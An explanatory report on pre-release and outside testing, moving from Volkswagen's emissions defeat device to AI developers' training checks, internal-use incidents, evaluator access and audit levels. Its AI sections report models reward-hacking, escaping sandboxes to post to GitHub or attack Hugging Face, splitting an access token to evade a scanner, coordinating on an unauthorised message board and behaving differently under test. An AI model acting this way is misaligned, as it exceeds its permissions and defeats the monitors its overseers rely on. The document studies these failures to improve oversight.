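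The researchers called the cars A, B and C in their report, accused nobody of cheating and limited their conclusions to those three vehicles. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens. The researchers delivered the report in May 2014, but Volkswagen engineers did not admit the deception to California's regulator until September 2015. By then Volkswagen had offered a voluntary recall, and regulators had demanded an explanation for the high emissions. The road measurements had revealed a large discrepancy, but it took a regulator with power over future sales to make Volkswagen explain it.

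Contag and colleagues later reconstructed the deception from engine software and technical documents. When the engine started, the software put the car into its clean mode if temperatures and air pressure were within ranges typical of both laboratories and ordinary roads. More elaborate versions then compared the distance driven and elapsed time with up to seven stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the drive no longer matched any profile, the software switched to road mode, in which the engine could, for example, recirculate less exhaust gas.

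The manufacturer only had to make sure that this detector never classified a test as ordinary driving. The detector could classify some ordinary driving as a test without causing a problem, because the car would keep its emissions low for longer. As long as the detector recognized every test, the car would have passed the official test no matter how many times it was repeated.

Volkswagen had commercial reasons to do this. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American limit and attracted enough buyers. Recirculating exhaust gas reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the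 rules required 120,000.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars in the United States, with emissions up to 40 times the standard. Scientific American reported that Volkswagen admitted 11 million of its diesels worldwide contained the software.

General Motors had used a similar trick in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. The cars ran a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which it never was during official tests. Contag and colleagues also found a simpler device in a Fiat, which cut back one emission control 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. By then the European laboratory test, which lasted about 20 minutes, would have been over.

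Many other cars also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Manufacturers generally claimed that their cars qualified for legal exemptions, such as those for protecting the engine. An unrepresentative test can thus mislead regulators on a large scale even when nobody breaks the law.

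The EU had begun to address this before the scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed road tests of 15 diesel cars and mentioned that a European Commission working group was already preparing to add real driving to type approval. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a more demanding laboratory test. Because traffic, route and driving style vary, software can't recognise the test just by matching the trip to a stored speed profile. The EU initially allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later 1.43 times. The road test covers only set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so emissions outside those ranges need separate checks. In 2020, new rules gave the Commission power to test cars already on the market and fine their manufacturers.

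The US regulator moved faster on deliberate cheating. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, the legal term for such software. Kirill Levchenko, one of Contag's co-authors, said in UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*, "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

### What strict testing before release costs

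Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) compares eight fields: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Outside experts wrote a case study of each. Microsoft concluded from these that strict testing before release, as is done for aircraft, medicines, medical devices and nuclear plants, gives strong assurance but can be expensive and slow to adapt. The experts also agreed that early choices about how to test are hard to undo.

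By contrast, cybersecurity and bank stress tests examine systems that depend heavily on a changing environment, so testers may use the results mainly to understand risks and less often to trigger penalties. In cybersecurity, outside researchers look for flaws in products already on sale and report them to the manufacturer, sometimes for a reward. Amanda Craig Deckard, a public policy director at Microsoft, suggests that this custom may have grown partly because software companies faced less pressure to test before release.

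Medicines may have the opposite problem. Microsoft's experts described a possible trade-off between heavy testing before approval and monitoring afterwards, and Craig Deckard said that required follow-up doesn't always happen. A company has much more reason to finish the trials it needs to start selling a drug than a later study that might end those sales. Regulators also have limited staff. None of this shows that relaxing the early trials would improve the later monitoring. An agency could keep the trials as they are and let a company continue selling a drug only if it completes the follow-up.

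Microsoft develops AI models, so it would benefit from lighter or more flexible requirements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that the company has agreed to submit its models to US and UK government institutes before release. Microsoft's point about cost is still credible, since Phase 3 alone takes one to four years. Timo Minssen, a law professor whom Microsoft interviewed about medical devices, made a narrower version of the argument. He warned that long approvals burden small companies and can delay useful products, but considered strict standards highly appropriate for high-risk devices, such as those that keep patients alive.

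### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers, like drug companies and Boeing, do most of the testing of their own products. The 737 MAX case suggests that any regime relying on this testing should require developers to pass on unfavourable results, and should give their staff a way to report concerns outside the company. In the Volkswagen case, a test of three cars for about $69,000 revealed excess emissions that years of official approvals had missed. This supports giving outsiders enough access to test AI systems under conditions that the developer didn't choose.

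The comparison is weaker on intended use, because the FDA can ask whether a drug helps patients with a certain disease at a certain dose, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it. Microsoft considers genome editing and nanoscience closer parallels, because experts in those fields find it hard to set risk thresholds before they know the application. This favours dividing the work, since the developer can test for dangers that arise in many settings, such as help with cyberattacks, and a hospital can test the particular system its patients will use.

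AI models also change much faster. A drug remains the same molecule throughout its trials and for decades afterwards, so evidence about it accumulates. A four-year trial of a chatbot would probably end long after its developer had replaced the model. Aviation's experience with updates is mixed. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft first approved in the 1960s, and the changes included MCAS, the flight-control software later implicated in two fatal crashes. An AI regime needs a rule for deciding which changes require new tests, and the developer's account of how large a change is may be a poor guide.

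Measurement is also less mature in AI. Thompson and colleagues could measure grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road and compare the result with a legal limit. Nobody has an equivalent unit for a model's honesty or its usefulness to an attacker, and scores can depend on the answer format. Microsoft recommends clearer definitions of what a test measures, standard methods, and results that can inform decisions about risk. Writing a strict pass mark into law before these are in place could entrench a poor measure, which is a practical reason to begin with requirements to test and disclose.

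Finally, some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which a drug can't do and a car can do only if somebody programs it to. Volkswagen's test detector was a separate function with stored curves, so Contag and colleagues could search for it in 926 versions of engine software and flag 406 as possible cases. A neural network has no comparable function for an inspector to find, and training may cause it to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it. Car regulators have relied on heavy fines to deter manufacturers from cheating, but fines can't deter a developer that doesn't know its model behaves differently when tested.

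## Testing by the developer before release

An AI developer can examine a model during training and can sometimes trace unwanted behavior to the training task that caused it. The developer can also repair, restrict or abandon the model before anyone else uses it. The tests below are listed in roughly the order developers run them.

| Test | What the developer measures | Reasons to repeat it | What is still cheap to change |
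|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Whether an honest attempt can succeed and whether cheating pays | Somebody edits the task, or a model cheats in it | The task |
| Intermediate versions | Abilities and habits as they develop | Further training, or an alarm from monitoring | The last few days of training |
| Before internal use | Behaviour with the tools and access that staff will give the model | A new version, wider access or an incident | Who can use the model and what it can reach |
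| Finished model | What it can do without safeguards, and what gets past them | More training, a changed filter or a new method of attack | Filters and access rules |
| Final review | Whether the evidence supports release | New evidence about the model or its safeguards | The date and terms of release |

### Training tasks

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each task has an environment, such as a folder of faulty code and a program that checks the repair. If the checker has a flaw, the model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

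Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that reviews every environment before and during training and sends suspicious ones to a person. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide how it reasons.

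In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff overhauled the underlying software, wrote a specification for environments and rewards, and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before it could be used in another training run. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. This figure doesn't measure how much cheating the models had learned, since some of the faults had nothing to do with cheating. It may also be too low, because reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms and the flagging system had missed other flawed environments.

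To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. In the cybersecurity simulations, the same model before this training and several released models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that reward hacking can cause serious misbehaviour. But the model was trained only on flawed environments, which is far from the normal mix, so the experiment doesn't show how much the flawed tenth affected Anthropic's released models.

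### Intermediate versions

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which it can test and return to. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had learned to do this in environments whose instructions did mention one. It was also adding too many disclaimers, because these earned a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, changed the environments and resumed, which lost three days of training.

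That repair meant discarding little work. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect a tendency to reward-hack until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding much more.

The February problem was also easy to spot because the model wrote its notes openly. Penalising whatever a monitor flags may train the model to evade the monitor rather than to behave well. When Anthropic added a new monitor to its riskier training environments that summer, it modified the design to avoid creating this incentive.

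OpenAI expanded its monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring that model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the new system, which OpenAI describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it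 covers.

OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers tested smaller runs. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model.

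### Internal use

Tests run just before public release come too late to prevent harm that occurs while a new model is still in internal use. During that period, somebody could steal the model, or an employee or contractor could misuse it, perhaps through internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. The model could also do harm while writing code or running experiments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a danger specific to AI companies, which is that a widely used internal model might manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence that staff use to judge their safety.

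Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview before staff could use the model in internal agent tools, according to the unofficial notes in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*. Testers can probably find common misbehaviour in a day, but they could easily miss behaviour that appears only when a model works on one problem for days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods revealed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. During one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which called for a public submission on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access.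 Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then made the submission. In another case, a scanner blocked an access token that the model was trying to use, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when its program ran.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity, although it published no counts. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the following weeks.

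Pausing access for a limited group of staff was easy, but the GitHub submission had lasting effects. OpenAI closed it quickly, yet other participants in the benchmark's public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

Developers now publish a fair amount about internal use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its review before internal deployment and its monitoring of internal use. It also covers an unreleased model, Model 2, which staff use heavily for software and engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release the model, so there would be no public launch to prompt a system card.

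In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House and the agencies.

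OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access and can halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to an article by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

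### The finished model, with and without safeguards

After training, the developer tests the model without its safeguards to learn what someone who stole it or bypassed the safeguards could do with it. The developer also tests it with the safeguards on to learn what ordinary users and less successful attackers can get from it. Sometimes the developer releases both versions. Anthropic released one model as Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It released the same model as Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

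Developers often test safeguards through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking its biological weapons filters. The company aimed for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all its bounty participants. In October 2026 it considered this goal met, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. This was Anthropic's own assessment, but such a system would be useful because a developer could rerun it after every change to a filter without organising another bounty.

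Testing without safeguards can itself cause harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet connection open, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access. Anthropic had largely relied on the environment being configured correctly as its only defence.

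The company paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Before resuming its own, it added a monitor that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks that, before every evaluation, testing partners verify the sandbox and have the model try to escape from it under close supervision. Partners should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task will often look for another way to complete it.

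### The final review

At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, they must explicitly approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

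OpenAI prepares one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. At both companies, the people who decide whether to deploy a model are also responsible for its commercial results.

In its review of Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low. It was less certain about biology, so it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain.

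### When the company frameworks require tests

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a three-month interval between tests. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and said the extra time had improved the quality of the work. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and introduced Risk Reports, to which the main deadlines now apply.

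Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, a slow or mistaken assessment delays disclosure. The reports may also be out of date by the time the public reads them. The August report described the situation on 15 July, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers quite a long time ago at the current pace.

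OpenAI ties its main requirements to test results. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra was the first model to reach "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended monitoring to all of the model's tool use. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September.

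OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says risk assessment "may take place" during development and after deployment, so early tests are allowed but not required. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. The August monitoring rule is stricter because it applies to all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment.

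Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies, counts version 3.0 of the framework among nine that set out when or how often to test. Such policies typically call for tests during training and before and after deployment. Google DeepMind's policy, like some of the others, also sets conditions for halting both development and deployment.

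A deadline ensures that someone eventually reviews the evidence, but developers can train and start using a new model well within six months. A rule based on test results can trigger action sooner, provided that the developer tests early enough and judges the results correctly. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI misjudged the model's abilities and left it unmonitored. For a new training run, it would be safer to require monitoring from the start and relax it only when tests show that the model is weak.

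### How far to rely on the developer

Only Anthropic could have repaired Mythos Preview in February, because it had the training records and a recent checkpoint and could change the environments the same week. An outside tester might have found the odd notes in the finished model, but could not have undone the training. OpenAI had similar advantages when it turned failures from internal use into tests and retrained its model.

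Developers also face commercial pressure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* acknowledges that safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version drops this commitment, on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

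Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted substantial delays. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. OpenAI postponed its largest training run. These decisions are evidence that safety concerns can override a schedule. But a model that attacks computer systems also threatens the company that runs it, so they are weaker evidence of what a developer would do about a danger that falls mainly on other people.

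Most of the evidence on shortened test periods comes from OpenAI. In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". That answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run in parallel, but less convincing for experiments with people or for faults that emerge only over long tasks, like those OpenAI found in 2026. Anthropic's reason for moving from three months to six also suggests that good elicitation takes time.

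According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

Developers also choose what to examine and what to publish. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. The August report also disclosed Anthropic's discovery that, for 11 months, its bioweapon filters had not been running on 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors, as Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. As a result, Anthropic downgraded the verdict it had published in February. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but anyone who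 relied on the February report was using an assessment that Anthropic later found too favourable.

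## Testing by outside evaluators

Anyone who relied on Anthropic's February report had to take the company's word for most of it. Outside evaluators give readers another basis for judging a developer's claims. They run their own tests, which mainly requires access to the model, or review the developer's evidence, which requires documents, raw data and staff who can answer questions.

### Running tests and reviewing evidence

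METR, a non-profit research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating. According to METR (2026), the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Counting those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

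METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. So an outside evaluator's conclusion can rest partly on the developer's numbers.

Outside evaluators also review the evidence developers give for their safety claims. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, citing a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also judged the survey too small and the answer options too coarse, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the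 possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It eventually agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Because METR both reviewed the report and tested the model, it could tell that the conclusion was probably right even though the report supported it poorly.

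Outside evaluators also attack developers' defences. In work published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities. Developers rely on these monitors to catch misbehaviour during internal use, so the exercises were probably more useful than another capability test would have been.

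Sometimes an outside evaluator simply confirms the developer's own assessment. In November 2025, METR agreed with OpenAI that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement on earlier OpenAI models. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. Such confirmation is useful if the evaluator had a realistic chance of finding a problem, which depends on the terms of the engagement.

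### Depth of access

Outside evaluators can do some testing without the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the developers were not involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. With only that access, a tester may be unable to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or is refusing to use it.

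For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a version without safeguards, which removes most of that ambiguity. It also let METR read the model's raw written reasoning, which can show whether an odd result was an honest mistake or a deliberate shortcut. METR observed the model reasoning about the test environment.

Even this access doesn't settle whether a model that seems to behave better has improved or has learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about internal incidents in which the model cheated or concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, since a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch worse. But if the next model seems to misbehave much less, METR argues that a traditional test before release can't determine why, because the evidence lies in the developer's training and monitoring systems.

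A reviewer needs unredacted internal documents. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received sample data from earlier alignment tests and a draft critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team (METR, 2025). METR also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on, but it could not publish the answers. A signed checklist commits the company to specific statements, though it doesn't prove that the assumptions are true.

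Investigating a serious incident requires even deeper access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026, they could not run the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. These steps may have been sensible precautions, but they prevented the investigators from changing details of the situation to see whether the model would still attack.

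Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, because every outsider with access is another way for confidential information to get out. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting evaluators work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. It also points to company mergers, where a small team may examine confidential records in an isolated "clean room".

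### Time and scope

OpenAI first planned to give the investigators of the Hugging Face incident two days on its premises. It invited them back twice because the data proved inadequate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three people spent six days there in total. According to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, when earlier accounts suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board and published its own report on the same day as the investigators, so it is hard to say how much of this was new to OpenAI.

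With so little time, the investigators had to let AI models read most of the transcripts. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* says in a footnote, which readers on the forum LessWrong highlighted, that one AI reviewer failed to state clearly that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another AI reviewer to check, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh. OpenAI paid for the investigation's computing, which was worth about $400,000 at list prices.

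OpenAI also set the scope, asking the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The LessWrong readers objected that the agents had been active before and after that week, and that the agreed list of seven questions didn't cover why the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. One reader still thought the result was much better than a report by OpenAI alone, which seems right. But when the developer chooses the questions, the answers can all be accurate and still leave out what matters most.

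Anthropic later agreed to broader terms for an investigation of its own incidents by METR. METR has eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend, and may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with the investigators.

### Payment and the choice of evaluator

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and reviews, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse payment because of its donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs a company's permission to investigate an incident there, and the LessWrong critics thought this was reason enough not to call the Hugging Face report independent.

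Few evaluators could raise that much, so if outside testing grows, developers will probably pay for most of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* points to Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Making payment independent of the result helps, but an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Rules in other fields treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. With so few leading AI developers, a specialist firm could hardly stay below such a limit.

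A developer that chooses its own evaluator might pick a firm with easy tests, or quietly replace one that found too many problems. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since contracts are confidential and some system cards don't name the evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between a developer and its auditor. It also proposes that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they examine, which would limit the choice of auditors because many of the best-qualified people do. In the longer term, it favours having someone other than the developer pay for audits. An easier first step would be for each developer to list every evaluator it engaged on a model, including those whose findings it didn't publish.

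### Who may publish

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", while calling it an excellent step forward. Anthropic had a similar veto over METR's October review of the company's August Risk Report.

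A developer's power to veto publication of an evaluator's report matters even if the developer never uses it, because the evaluator may soften a sentence to avoid an argument. Readers see only the published reports and can't tell whether this happened.

METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement, reposted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In the public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR declared that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack made a similar declaration. Such a declaration takes little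 effort and is useful because readers can learn whether the missing information matters while the developer keeps its secrets.

### Levels of assurance

Readers learn very little from the phrase "independently tested" when terms vary this much. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and many co-authors published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

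| Level | Time and typical access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions, reasoning traces, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
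| AAL-2, moderate | Months; incident records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception involving tampered monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
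| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on the computing hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes the costs as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January, it described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report among the first examples. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026 and said AAL-4 was not yet possible. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents appears to offer roughly AAL-2 access, but only for a set of incidents, not the whole company.

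An audit can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer may have a well-controlled public product and an internal model with far broader permissions, and an auditor who sees only the product would miss the larger risk. The paper also recommends that every finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change.

The people behind the proposal have an interest in it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, had just founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for such audits. The co-authors include staff of METR and of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, and both organisations might well carry out the audits. Someone without that interest should probably decide how much auditing to require, though the interest is no reason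 to reject the levels.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* offers a prototype review process for the more ordinary systems that a firm or public agency builds for a particular job. A reviewer identifies the people who lead, design, build, deploy and use the system, and those it affects. The reviewer then interviews them and collects data, code and documents. For each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, the reviewer grades the process and the outcome on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

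The whole system then receives one of four final grades: meets best practice, meets only baseline expectations, fails to meet baseline expectations, or "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Outside evaluators of large models could usefully copy the last grade, since a developer that withheld evidence would receive a poor grade instead of a favourable report with a footnote about the missing evidence.

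The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. They learned that managers had pushed for the tool in order to show they were doing something with AI, and that its builders had not properly consulted its intended users, neither of which a benchmark would have revealed. The firm never put the tool into use. The other system helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and one user complained of having no way to learn what effect the model had on people.

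In both trials, the researchers reviewed work already done and collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested only half of their method. They also interviewed six experts, who mostly found the prototype comprehensive, although one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. A lawyer at a large car company could not "fathom" any of their past employers volunteering for such a review. The researchers accept that companies currently have little incentive to volunteer.

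### The test-environment incidents of 2026

Outside testing can also create risks, particularly when two organisations share responsibility for a test. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an attack on Hugging Face by its models, which had escaped an isolated test environment to carry it out (IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* outlines the events). Anthropic began checking its own records two days later.

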